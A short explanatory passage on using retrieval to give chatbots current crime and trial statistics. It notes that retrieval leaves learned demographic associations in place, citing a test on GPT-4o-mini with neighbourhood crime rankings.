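A chatbot can also look up the official figure and put it in the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval. This should work well for a direct question about trial rates, and it keeps the answer current. But retrieval leaves the model's learned associations in place. When Nguyen and Lin gave GPT-4o-mini the actual crime rankings of neighbourhoods, one demographic association weakened and another strengthened.

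Retrieval also depends on the system detecting when a statistic is needed. A user who describes an arrest as a dramatic scene may not ask for a statistic, and reliable figures may not exist for some events, such as confessions on the witness stand.
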